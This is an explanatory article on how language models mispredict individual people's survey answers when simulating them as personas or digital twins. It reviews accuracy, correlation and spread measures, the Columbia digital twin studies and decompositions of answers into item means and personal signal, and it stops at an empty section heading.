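# How language models mispredict individual people, and what the errors suggest for aligning models to users

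## What it means to predict one person's answer

A large language model is a program that learns from vast quantities of text to continue a piece of writing. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Researchers also use them to predict how a particular person would answer a survey question. They give the model a description of the person, called the persona, and an item, which is one question that a survey or experiment puts to many people. The model then predicts the person's stance, the position they take on the question by choosing from a list or marking a scale. In some studies, the model instead predicts the stance shift, which is how much and in what direction a person's stance changes after some information, argument or discussion. In both cases, the researchers leave the person's real answer out of the prompt and compare it with the prediction.

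Personas vary widely in size. The smallest hold a few demographic facts. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) used transcripts of two-hour interviews with about 1,000 people. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the model each participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, about 128,000 characters per person. A model that answers as a real person, using that much data about them, is called a digital twin. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) draws on a panel that surveys the same people repeatedly and uses their past answers to predict held-out ones. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, used only Facebook posts. GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral read each user's posts and then filled in a 60-question personality questionnaire as that user.

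Predicting individual answers matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because people intend different things. An assistant that adapts to its user acts on a guess about what that user thinks or wants. If the guess actually describes the average user, or the average user of the same age and political party, it will be right often enough for the assistant to seem competent. But it will be wrong for users whose views are unusual for their group, and a test that averages over users can hide these errors.

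### Origins in simulated survey samples

Early work tried to imitate samples of respondents. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) took real participants in the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of US voters, and wrote a short first-person backstory for each from up to ten facts, such as race, age, church attendance and party. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, then completed a sentence about how that person had voted. The researchers called the artificial respondents a "silicon sample" and used "algorithmic fidelity" for the match between the model's patterns of attitudes and those of human groups. They wrote that algorithmic fidelity does not imply that the model can simulate a specific person, and their study of wider survey answers did not compare the model's answers with those of individuals.

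In their vote study, GPT-3 agreed with the participant's own reported vote in 85% of cases for 2012, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020. But the backstory included party identification, which by itself predicts most votes. Agreement was 97% among strong partisans in all three years, and 59%, 62% and 53% among pure independents, where random guessing between the two candidates would get 50%. At the sample level, *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that silicon samples from GPT-5.4, a much newer model, still diverge meaningfully from human ones for a less-studied national population.

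In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) studied which groups' opinions a model expresses. They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls and compared the models' answers with those of 60 US demographic groups. Most models matched a group's answers slightly better when told to answer as a member of that group, but they still represented some groups better than others. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had gone through post-training, which uses example answers and rewards to turn a model of raw text into an assistant. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, so it gave a group's most common view as if every member held it. Santurkar and colleagues connected their findings to personalization, where a model adapts to its user, and warned that such adaptation could also deepen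 polarization.

### The measures

Individual-level accuracy is the score that most readers will meet first. It takes the average distance between predicted and real answers, as a share of the answer scale, and subtracts it from one:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } |\text{prediction} - \text{answer}|}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

On a scale from 1 to 7, a prediction of 6 for somebody who answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833, because it is off by 1 point out of a possible 6. Random guesses also score well above zero. On a scale from 0 to 100, a random guess misses a true answer of 50 by 25 points on average, and a true answer of 0 or 100 by 50 points, so its average score is between 0.5 and 0.75. Peng and colleagues put the score of random answers at 0.629 across the items in their study.

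Across-person correlation is the correlation, within one item, between the predicted and real answers of everyone who answered it. A value of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real answers, even if they are all too high or too low. A value near 0 means that the predictions do not help tell people apart. If the model predicts the same answer for everyone, the correlation is undefined, and Peng and colleagues count it as 0.

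Spread is the standard deviation of the predictions for an item divided by the standard deviation of the real answers. A ratio below 1, called under-dispersion, means the predictions vary less from person to person than the real answers do.

A small example shows that these measures can give very different results. Three people answer two items on a scale from 0 to 100. On item A they answer 80, 70 and 90, and on item B they answer 20, 30 and 10. The item mean, the average human answer to an item, is 80 for A and 20 for B. Each person's deviation is their answer minus the item mean, so the third person's deviation is +10 on A and −10 on B. Here are three ways of predicting the six answers.

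| Predictor | Item A | Item B | Accuracy | Correlation over all six answers | Across-person correlation | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item mean for everyone | 80, 80, 80 | 20, 20, 20 | 93.3% | 0.965 | none (counts as 0) | 0 |
| Real answers, wrong people | 70, 90, 80 | 30, 10, 20 | 86.7% | 0.897 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Right order, 15 points too close to the middle | 65, 55, 75 | 35, 45, 25 | 85.0% | 0.973 | 1 | 1 |

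The item mean is the most accurate predictor. Its errors on each item are 0, 10 and 10 points, an average of 6.7, but it contains no information about who differs from whom. Its correlation over all six answers is nearly perfect because items A and B lie 60 points apart and the predictions get that gap right. The predictor in the last row scores eight points lower on accuracy, but it is the only one of the three that shows who supports A most. Its correlation over all six answers is nearly the same as the item mean's.

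A published "correlation between model and human" can be calculated across people for a given item or across items for a given person. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports both. Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation for their interview agents than Peng and colleagues did for digital twins, but, as Peng and colleagues point out, the interview figure was calculated across questions within each participant. A model can achieve much of such a correlation by predicting which questions most people say yes to.

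(The item mean is a yardstick here and not a rival method. Somebody has to ask other people the question before it exists.)

### How far people agree with themselves

A score also needs an upper reference point, because people asked the same question twice do not always give the same answer. The limit this inconsistency places on prediction is called the test-retest ceiling. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a data set built by Olivier Toubia and colleagues for digital twins, includes questions that participants answered on two occasions. Using one answer to predict the other gives an average accuracy of 81.72% over 17 tasks. Some model scores are reported as a fraction of such a ceiling. The 85% that Park and colleagues reported on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, is the agents' accuracy divided by the participants' own accuracy in reproducing their answers two weeks later.

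Such ratios make predictions look better than they are. Suppose that the three people in the example, when asked again, give answers that differ from their first ones by 8 points on average. Their retest accuracy is then 92%. The item mean, which predicts the same answer for everyone, is 93.3% accurate, so dividing by retest accuracy gives it a score of 101% of human consistency.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, apply the ceiling to the deviations instead, which removes the part that is easy to predict. Across 49 items from Twin-2K-500, answered twice a median of about four weeks apart, participants' deviations correlated 0.612 with their earlier ones. If each deviation is a stable part plus random noise, 0.612 is also the stable share of the variance, and therefore the highest squared correlation any predictor can reach. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.78,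 the square root of 0.612. A person's earlier answer is therefore a good predictor but not the best possible one, because it also contains noise.

### Right answers, wrong people

The predictions for item A in the middle row of the table are 70, 90 and 80. These are exactly the answers the three people gave, but each is matched to the wrong person. This wouldn't matter to a pollster, because the mean and the whole distribution are right.

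The measure in Santurkar and colleagues' study shows why a population score cannot detect the error. They score the match between two distributions as 1 − W/(N − 1), where N is the number of answer options and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average movement that turns one distribution into the other. The formula resembles the one for individual-level accuracy, but for two equally long lists of answers, W is the average gap after sorting both lists from low to high, which discards who gave each answer. In the middle row, the sorted lists are identical, so the score is a perfect 1.

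Ahn and colleagues separate three levels of fidelity. The predictions for an item may match the mean answer, then also the distribution of answers around it, and then also how each person deviates from the mean. Shuffling the predictions among people doesn't change their mean or distribution, but it destroys the match to individuals.

Models can fail even to predict how answers are distributed across a group, let alone what one person will answer. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, against an unpublished 2010 experiment on how many packs of instant noodles Korean shoppers would buy under 12 promotions. Several models came reasonably close to the average quantities. But even the best model was more than twice as far from the human distributions as a single pooled distribution that ignores the promotion.

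The error in the middle row also occurs when models predict the answers of whole groups rather than individuals. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) compared World Values Survey data with predictions from six open-weight models, both as released and after further training on survey data, and from GPT-5.6 Terra and the older Mixtral-8x7B. Across 164 combinations of model variant, question and way of eliciting the answer, the median accuracy for groups was about 0.83. The paper also measured whether groups that resemble each other in the survey resemble each other in the predictions. The median on that measure was about 0.06, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Even the models that produced enough variation between groups mostly assigned it to the wrong groups.

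The most direct comparison for individual people comes from Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They built 14,000 personas, each based on one respondent in the European Social Survey, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as each persona. They also estimated the typical human answer for each persona. Gemini's answers correlated 0.59 with the typical answer and 0.28 with the actual person's answer, and GPT-5-mini's correlated 0.55 and 0.26. Both models matched the typical answer more closely than the real respondents did, whose answers correlated 0.44 with it.

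### Swapping the person

A person-swap test checks whether a score depends on matching predictions to the right person. One of its two forms keeps the predictions unchanged and scores them against someone else's answers. Ahn and colleagues did this 10,000 times with GPT-4.1's predictions for the Columbia digital twins, reassigning them among participants in the same study. The squared correlation between predicted and real deviations was 4.44% with the right people and never rose above 0.036% with the wrong ones. The predictions therefore contained some information specific to the right person, but not much.

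The other form changes the prompt. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) gave models eight of a respondent's earlier answers and a demographic record, which belonged either to the respondent or to a random stranger. Across eleven open-weight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the stranger's record moved estimates of overall opinion about as much as the respondent's own. When the researchers removed the earlier answers, leaving only the record, either record improved those estimates by 8 to 10 percentage points. The choice of record mattered more for differences between groups. In a Pew survey, the median model reproduced 22.6% of the real group differences with no record, 41.8% with the right one and 11.6% with a stranger's. Of the three hosted models they also ran, GPT-6.1 Terra was an exception on overall opinion, gaining only a third as much from a stranger's record as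 from the right one. But in general, a better population estimate after adding personal data is weak evidence that the model used the data to understand that person.

A simpler check is to test the model without any information about the person. Di Cursi and colleagues had their models fill in the personality questionnaire without any posts, and found that adding a user's posts did not consistently reduce the error. The models did best on people near the middle of each trait, where a generic answer is nearly right. *Who are you?* (2026) proposes a harder test, in which an interrogator talks to the real person and an impersonator at the same time, and the machine has to impersonate the person more convincingly than the person's own friends do.

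Controls like these are still rare. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that use model predictions in place of human answers. Thirty-five checked only item means, and 11 also checked distributions. The other six compared predictions with each participant's answers over several questions, but none reported how well the item mean would have predicted those answers.

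## Columbia's digital twins: 19 studies of the same people

The two earliest tests of digital twins, by Park and colleagues and by the Columbia University group behind *Twin-2K-500*, relied mostly on well-known surveys and experiments. Descriptions of those experiments may have been in the models' training data, so a good score could come partly from memorization. To reduce this risk, the Columbia group ran new studies with the same participants. Peng and colleagues released the results as a preprint in 2025 and published them in *Science Advances* in 2026.

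### Building and testing the twins

A team of 23 researchers ran 19 studies between April and June 2025, on subjects including surcharges, online privacy, political donations and luxury goods. In total, 1,784 people took part, each in seven or eight studies on average. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance, each a single answer or a score, such as how willing someone is to share a particular article. An outcome corresponds to an item in the measures described above. The researchers registered no hypotheses about how well the twins would do, and found the five distortions described below by exploring the data afterwards.

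Each twin was a long prompt to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The prompt began with instructions to answer as a particular person, to stay consistent with that person's earlier answers and to allow for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases". The earlier answers came next: 279 on personality, 85 on cognitive abilities, 48 from experiments on heuristics and biases, 40 on whether they would buy products at given prices, 34 on economic preferences and 14 on demographics. Participants had spent an average of 145 minutes giving these answers. The new survey followed, without the person's responses to it. When an experiment showed people different versions of a question, each twin received the version that its human counterpart had seen.

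Peng and colleagues compared these full personas with three simpler predictors. The first was the same model given only the 14 demographic answers. The second, which they call the empty persona, was the same model given no personal information. The third drew answers at random from the scale.

| Predictor | Individual-level accuracy | Across-person correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full persona, about 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
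| Demographics only, 14 answers | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Empty persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

### What 500 answers added

The full persona was 0.119 more accurate than random answers, and the empty persona was 0.105 more accurate, so about 88% of the improvement came from the model's general idea of how people answer. The remaining 0.014 is statistically significant but small, and the difference between giving the model 500 answers and giving it 14 demographic ones is not statistically significant (p = 0.37). The next section discusses a later reanalysis of the same data that calculates how much of the score the item mean can explain.

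The personal data improved correlation more, raising it by about a third over the demographic persona, from 0.145 to 0.197. The correlation was positive in 157 of the 164 outcomes, significantly so in 97. But a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people, and some of that may not reflect anything personal. The empty persona, which included no information about the person, reached 0.080 because people saw different versions of some questions and the model's answers changed with the version, partly in the way people's did.

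Giving digital twins the full persona can make their predictions much better at ranking people but hardly any closer to people's actual answers. In a study of emotional priming, participants wrote about a recent experience, for example one in which they had lacked control, and then rated how they felt. For the rating of lack of control, the twins' correlation with their human counterparts rose from 0.105 with demographics alone to 0.555 with the full persona, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

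Twins that rank people only weakly can still be of some use for finding those most open to a proposal. But an assistant that has to decide whether its own user would agree to the proposal needs to predict the level of that user's answer, and the personal data barely helped with that.

Correlations were higher for outcomes about cognition and people's interactions with technology, and lower for political outcomes, although only 12 of the 164 outcomes were political. They were also lower where one answer was more socially desirable than the others. In a study of online advertising, the twins as a group ranked practices by how badly they violated privacy in much the same order as the humans did, but each twin's scores had almost no correlation with those of the person it represented.

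### Other models and a conventional method

Peng and colleagues also tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained further on the original 500 answers, but none did significantly better than the standard GPT-4.1. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that other researchers had trained on 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments, did worse. The best overall result came from GPT-4.1 with its temperature, which controls randomness, lowered from 0.7 to 0. Its accuracy was 0.752 and its correlation was 0.232. These figures describe the systems of 2025, which newer models have since replaced.

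Shortening the persona made little difference either. A summary of about 13,000 characters, which gave personality scores and percentile ranks instead of individual answers, performed about as well as the full 128,000-character persona.

A low correlation could mean that the language model made poor use of the persona, or that the persona contained little information relevant to the new questions. To separate these explanations, the researchers used XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning model that combines many small decision trees. For each of the 106 outcomes with more than 650 respondents, they trained XGBoost on some participants' personas and real answers, then used it to predict the other participants' answers.

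With the full personas, XGBoost needed real answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation. With demographics only, it needed about 225. This is the study's most favourable result for the twins, because the language model was given nobody's answers to the new question. Researchers can use the twins to roughly rank people on a question that nobody has asked yet, which would otherwise take a survey of nearly 200 people. To match the twins' accuracy, XGBoost needed only about 75 real answers.

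Even after training on 650 people, XGBoost's correlation stayed below 0.29. Peng and colleagues conclude that the 500 answers have limited power to predict responses in these studies, however good the model. That seems broadly right, but 650 examples are few for a method that has to pick out the useful answers from hundreds, and a better method might find more of them. Participants also answered the new questions only once, so the test-retest ceiling for these outcomes is unknown.

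### Too close to the generic answer

Peng and colleagues call the first of their five distortions insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins differ too little from one another and from the generic model. The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the human answers in 154 of the 164 outcomes, significantly so in 140. Full-persona twins' answers were also closer to the empty persona's (a distance of 0.175, as a share of the scale) than to those of the people they were supposed to represent (0.252).

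In an extreme case, from a study of attitudes to redistribution, almost 100% of the twins answered that their father had only completed high school. The 14 demographic answers do not include the father's education, so the model had to guess. High school may well be a sensible guess for each person, but repeating it across the sample produces a population in which almost no one's father went to university or left school early.

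Peng and colleagues propose the human standard deviation as a benchmark for progress, on which better twins should vary as much as people do. For a simulated sample this makes sense. For predicting individuals it can make matters worse. Let *r* be the across-person correlation and *s* the spread. If the average prediction is right, then

$$\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the real answers}} = 1 + s^2 - 2rs$$

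Predicting the item mean for everyone gives *s* = 0 and a ratio of 1. With a correlation of 0.2 and as much spread as the human answers, the ratio is 1.6, so the errors are 60% larger than if the model had predicted the mean for everyone. The lowest error comes at *s* = 0.2, where the ratio is 0.96. A predictor that knows little about people should therefore keep its predictions close together, and the twins' under-dispersion is partly a symptom of their low correlation. Spreading their predictions further apart without better information would make the errors larger.

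Part of the 0.252 distance between twins and people also reflects people's own inconsistency, which no predictor could remove. When the participants repeated questions from the original survey, their two answers differed by about 0.18 of the scale. Those questions were different from the ones used to test the twins, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that even a perfect twin's answers would have been some distance from its human's.

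### Falling back on demographics

If the twins move away from the generic answer, they may move towards the typical answer of a demographic group. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a news release on the study, gives the example of a twin that answers like an average woman rather than a particular one. Peng and colleagues tested for this by comparing full-persona twins with twins that had only the 14 demographic answers. The two sets of answers were 0.132 apart on average, closer than the full-persona twins' answers were to those of the empty persona or real people. The researchers take this as evidence that the twins rely heavily on demographics.

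The similarity between the two predictions is indirect evidence of stereotyping. The full persona begins with the same 14 answers, so the predictions should be somewhat similar even if the model uses everything it has. The rise in correlation also means that when the twins departed from the demographic prediction, they tended to do so in the right direction. Stereotyping in the stricter sense means that group membership explains more of the variation in predicted answers than in real people's answers. Testing for that requires comparing group differences. Studies of the General Social Survey and Pew's polls, discussed later, make that comparison with an index.

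One of the 19 studies asked whether the government should regulate fees and surcharges, such as those added to the advertised price of a ticket. Conservatives supported regulation less than liberals did, among both the humans and their digital twins. But the twins exaggerated the link with ideology, and in particular overstated how much liberal participants favoured regulation. An assistant with the same error would correctly predict that liberals lean towards regulation, but would overestimate support among the many who are lukewarm.

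*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), by outside researchers, discusses both distortions. It recommends checking variation within groups as well as differences between them. It also warns against tuning simulations to what people find realistic, because its participants sometimes accepted familiar stereotypes and questioned only unfamiliar ones. It gives the example of a city that simulates its residents before planning a service. If the simulated conservatives all prefer paper forms, the city may reduce its digital outreach to conservatives because of a stereotype.

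Park and colleagues have since tested their own simulations for the five distortions. In the revised version of their interview study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), they report that richer personal data reduced most of the distortions but did not eliminate them. Simulations based on both an interview and survey answers matched the real person more often than they matched a prediction from demographics alone. This result is more encouraging than Columbia's and suggests that part of the problem is what the persona contains. But the two groups studied different people and used different questions and measures, so the difference cannot be attributed to the interviews alone.

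### Who is predicted worst

The third distortion, representation bias, is that the twins are more accurate for some groups of people than for others. Peng and colleagues calculated each twin's accuracy over all the outcomes its participant had answered. They then trained an XGBoost model to predict this accuracy from the participant's demographics, and used it to estimate the effect of each characteristic with the others held constant.

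The twins were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, for those with extreme political views, and for those who attended religious services very often or hardly at all. An average answer is also likely to serve these people badly, and some of them have the least opportunity to correct a system that misjudges them.

The explanation may differ between groups. Peng and colleagues suggest that the training data contain more text by, or about, educated people and moderates. Another, simpler possibility for political moderates is that predictions near the middle of a scale are closest to people who answer there, as in Di Cursi and colleagues' personality tests. The gap by education is harder to explain this way. It could partly reflect how consistently people answer, since the analysis doesn't adjust each group's score for its own test-retest ceiling.

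The evidence for representation bias comes from pooling all 19 studies, so no single study establishes it. But the question about fathers' education shows how twins can be more accurate for one group than another even when the model treats everyone the same. Answering "high school" for everybody is correct only for people whose fathers' education ended there, so if one group has a larger share of such people, its twins will be more accurate on this question.

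More personal data appears to narrow the gaps in accuracy between groups. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, accuracy varied less by education, income and ideology when simulations were based on people's own reports than when they were based on demographics.

### Answers that lean one way

The errors described so far could all come from a model that has too little information about the person and predicts an average instead. Ideological bias is different because the average itself is wrong. Across all 164 outcomes, the twins' mean answer differed from the human mean by 0.352 human standard deviations, and the difference was significant for 105 of them. The mean of a sample of about ten people would typically be wrong by a similar amount.

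To see whether these errors were in a consistent direction, Peng and colleagues looked at 31 broader, preregistered comparisons between twins and humans. They describe the twins as "pro-human" and "pro-technology". In a study of job preferences, the twins' answers were more accepting of algorithms that screen applicants than the participants' own. The twins' answers also put more weight on an employer's sustainability and work-life balance, and less on its prestige. Elsewhere, the twins rated online targeting as less intrusive and other people as fairer and more trustworthy, and their answers showed more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare.

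A study of political donors shows how this could mislead. The participants disapproved of people who donate to both parties, especially if the motive seemed to be access or some other private advantage. The twins judged the same donors more leniently, and sometimes even favourably. Somebody who consulted the twins before making such donations would have expected little disapproval.

The labels are less precise than the individual results. The researchers chose them after seeing the data, and "pro-human" covers views that fit poorly together, such as support for higher taxes for healthcare and the belief that people should take care of themselves. DAPLab, a Columbia laboratory to which several of the researchers belong, calls the tendency a "blue-shift" in its summary of the wider project, meaning that richer persona descriptions lead to more progressive answers. If this holds generally, it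 is worrying for personalization, because the bias would grow with the amount of data about the user. The 19 studies support a progressive lean on some questions but not on others. In a study of whether it is fair to aim advertising at demographic groups, the twins' average ratings closely matched the human ones.

The cause of the lean is unknown. It could come from the training text, post-training, or the general instructions under which a model runs. The Columbia comparisons cannot distinguish between these because all the ones that show the lean used the same model, GPT-4.1.

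### Too rational and too well read

The last distortion, hyper-rationality, concerns knowledge and reasoning. Peng and colleagues looked for it in questions with a correct answer and in experiments where people usually depart from strict rationality. In the study of fees and surcharges, the twins scored far higher than their human counterparts on knowledge of the subject. In a study of streaming and social media, the twins' answers showed more awareness of how recommendation algorithms work and a greater tendency to choose content strategically to influence later recommendations. A model can't easily answer as someone who lacks a fact that is available to the model. Neither the instruction to allow for human limitations nor the persona, which included the person's own answers to 48 questions on heuristics and biases, solved this.

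The twins also missed the attraction effect. The human participants chose an option more often when a clearly inferior version of it was shown next to it, but the twins did not. Neither group showed the related compromise effect, a preference for the middle option.

Excess rationality does not describe all of the twins' errors. The researchers also tested the effect of defaults, the options that apply unless a person chooses otherwise, in a classic scenario about organ donation and a less familiar one about green electricity. The human participants stuck with the default for electricity but not for organ donation. The twins did the reverse, showing a strong default effect for organ donation and none for electricity. In the organ donation case, the model reproduced a bias from the published literature that these participants did not have.

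The same thing happened in an experiment on misinformation with 1,003 participants. Earlier research had found that prompting people to think about accuracy makes them better at sharing true headlines over false ones. The Columbia researchers replaced the original political headlines with entertaining ones, such as a true story about a stolen gold toilet. Some participants first rated the accuracy of two unrelated headlines, and all then said on a six-point scale how likely they were to share each of 16 headlines. Rating accuracy first widened the gap between true and false headlines by 0.05 points among the humans, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by 0.61 points among the twins. Asking whether accuracy matters widened it by 0.03 points among the humans and 0.44 among the twins.

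The model predicted the published result, but these people did not behave that way, which is a reason for caution when using models to predict how people respond to information. The twins responded too strongly in some studies and too weakly in others. Writing about gratitude or a lack of control changed their stated feelings more than it changed people's, but a request to consider the other side of an issue changed their attitudes less. A single correction, such as halving every predicted effect, would therefore fix some of these errors and make others worse.

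People are not good at predicting where the twins will fail, either. The researchers asked 68 respondents, mostly academics, managers and students, to predict the results of five of the experiments for both the humans and the twins. The real human effect fell within the 95% confidence interval of the average forecast in all five, but the twins' effect fell outside the interval for their forecast in three.

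### Missing biases in other models

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, by Yufei Zhang and Zhihao Ma of Nanjing University, tests whether other models also lack human biases. They ran 16 of the original experiments and compared the results with the effects measured in the same Columbia participants. In the paper's June 2026 version, DeepSeek V4-Flash showed 11 of the effects, the most of any model. Two 2025 versions of DeepSeek V3 showed 7 each, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 2.5 Max 6 each, and Gemma 4 31B 5. DeepSeek improved considerably from one generation to the next, but Gemma 4, also a recent model, came last. The two V3 models had the highest individual-level accuracy, about 72%, so the most accurate models were not the ones that behaved most like people in the experiments.

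In some tasks, the models failed almost completely to predict how people behave. In a test of anchoring, people see an arbitrary number before estimating how many African countries there are, and the number pulls their estimates towards it. Three of the models instead gave the correct figure of 54 in 93% to almost 100% of cases. In another task, the best strategy is to bet on the more likely outcome every time. All six models did this, but only 30% of the human participants did. When a vaccine carries a small risk of its own, about 45% of people typically refuse it, even though refusing is more dangerous. Five of the models predicted refusal rates between 0.2% and 9.4%.

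These results show that the distortion is not limited to GPT-4.1, but because the participants are the same as Columbia's, they don't show that it would appear with other people. Zhang and Ma ran a different test on a separate sample, a panel that followed people through the COVID-19 pandemic. Accuracy was mostly between 0.75 and 0.80, and telling the models the date or what was happening at the time hardly changed it. DeepSeek V4-Flash's accuracy, for example, stayed between 0.765 and 0.770 whatever the prompt said about the period.

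Personal data helped more in their tests on personality, where the models predicted answers to questionnaires on the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits. The models did best when given everything known about the person, but they did nearly as well with a smaller selection of information relevant to those traits. Both worked clearly better than demographics. The relevance of the data therefore matters more than the amount. This may be why predictions of "lack of control" improved so much in the Columbia study, since more than half of the persona consisted of personality questions, while most of the other outcomes were less closely related to anything the person had been asked before.

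Zhang and Ma also tried to correct the personality predictions afterwards. Adjusting them to match the distribution of human answers lowered their correlation with individual answers in every model. A regression that corrected the average error on each question worked better. It removed most of the difference in mean trait scores but left the correlations across people almost unchanged.

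## How much of a high accuracy score comes from the average answer

The strongest claim that a language model can answer as a particular person comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which used interviews to simulate its participants. It reported that the simulated people matched participants' answers to the General Social Survey 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later. This appears far better than the result for Columbia's digital twins.

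The researchers recruited 1,052 Americans, chosen to resemble the country in age, region, education, race and politics. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for another project. The questions ranged from life stories to policing, and the transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. To predict a person's answer, they put that person's whole transcript into the prompt of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, and told it to imitate the person.

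The survey test used 177 questions with an average of 3.7 answer options, so random guessing would be right 27% of the time. The simulated people, which the researchers call agents, picked the same option as the real person 68.85% of the time. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they picked their own earlier option 81.25% of the time. Dividing the agents' accuracy by the participants' consistency gives 0.85.

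Agents that received only age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71 on the same ratio, and agents that received a short self-description scored 0.70. The interviews added 0.14 or 0.15 to the ratio. A ratio of 0.71 means that about 58% of the answers were right. So four facts, plus the model's general estimate of how Americans answer, raised the score from 27% to 58%, and the two-hour interviews raised it to 69%.

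The content of the interviews seems to have mattered more than the wording. When the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the transcripts as bullet points, which kept the facts but lost the person's way of speaking, the ratio was still 0.83. When they deleted 80% of each transcript at random, it was still 0.79. For 100 participants, they also built agents from answers to other surveys and economic games. The ratio for these agents was 0.76, and the researchers concluded that interviews work better than questionnaires. *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, a revision from April 2026, weakens that conclusion. On held-out questions, the ratio was 0.83 with interviews, 0.82 with survey answers, 0.86 with both and 0.74 with demographics.

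The interviews helped less on other tests. For Big Five personality scores, the correlation, again divided by people's own consistency, was 0.80 with interviews, 0.75 with the short self-description and 0.55 with demographics. In economic games, where participants played for real money, the interview agents' errors were no smaller than the demographic agents'.

Park and colleagues also compared the effects of five experiments on people and on agents, and found a correlation of 0.98. But one experiment had an effect of 9.45 standard deviations on people, while the other four had effects below 1. Any prediction that gets the largest effect roughly right will correlate strongly with the human results, and even agents given only demographic information reached 0.93. Over the other four experiments, the correlation is about 0.75. The agents also exaggerated the effects. In one experiment, the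 effect was 2.97 standard deviations for the agents and 0.33 for people.

The 2024 version of the study doesn't report how well a predictor would score by giving the most common answer to every question, so it is unclear how much of the 85% required any knowledge of the person.

### Taking an answer apart

Ahn and colleagues measured how much the average answer can explain in other data sets. Their method splits each answer into parts. If people rate a policy at 60 out of 100 on average and one person rates it 85, the item mean is 60 and that person's deviation is +25.

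Some of that deviation is noise. If the person would typically answer 80 when asked repeatedly, then 20 points of the deviation are a stable signal and the other 5 happened to appear on this occasion. The stable signal has two parts as well. If this person's typical answers are 5 points above other people's across all items, those 5 points are the person signal, a general tendency to answer high. The remaining 15 points are the person-by-item signal, which is what this person thinks about this policy in particular. The answer is then 60 + 5 + 15 + 5 = 85. Leaving out some small terms for changes between occasions, the model is

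$$z_{pit} = m_i + \theta_p + \gamma_{pi} + e_{pit}$$

where *z* is the answer of person *p* to item *i* on occasion *t*, *m* is the item mean, θ is the person signal, γ is the person-by-item signal and *e* is noise.

The sizes of these parts can be estimated when many people answer many items twice, but not from a single answer. A tendency to answer high on most items both times is person signal. An unusually high answer to one item that recurs weeks later is person-by-item signal. A departure that doesn't recur is noise. Ahn and colleagues estimated the share of each part from the 49 repeated items in *Twin-2K-500*, then calculated how much of each signal two predictors recovered. The predictors were the person's earlier answer to the same item and GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025, which received the persona without that earlier answer.

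| Part of the deviation | Share of variance | Recovered by the earlier answer | Recovered by GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person signal | 6.4% | 88% | 32% |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | 58% | 10% |
| Noise | 38.8% | none | none |

The person signal and the person-by-item signal add up to the test-retest ceiling of 61.2%. The person-by-item signal is about 8.5 times as large, so knowing that a user is generally agreeable or generally critical does little to help an assistant predict their answers. Most of what is stable in a person's answers is specific to particular questions, and the model recovered about a tenth of that part.

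Differences between item means account for only a quarter of the total variance in answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the variance between items is about 226, and the variance of individual answers around their item's mean is about 677. A model can miss most of the variation around the item means and still have a respectable accuracy, because an average error of 25 points gives an accuracy of 75%.

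To score only the deviations, Ahn and colleagues use what they call de-meaned R²:

$$R^2_{\text{de-meaned}} = \operatorname{Corr}^2\left(z_{pi} - m_i,\ \hat{z}_{pi} - m_i\right)$$

Here *ẑ* is the model's prediction, and the correlation is computed over all person-item pairs. If the model predicts the item mean for everybody, the second term is zero for every pair, so the model gets no credit.

The formula subtracts the human mean from the predictions, so a model scores lower if its average prediction for an item is too high or too low, even if it ranks people perfectly. In the first section's table, the predictor with the right order but answers 15 points too close to the middle would score only 23%. It would score 100% if the formula subtracted the predictor's own mean for each item instead. The choice makes little difference for GPT-4.1 on Columbia's studies, where it scores 4.44% with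 the human mean subtracted and 5.70% with its own mean subtracted.

### The average as a competitor

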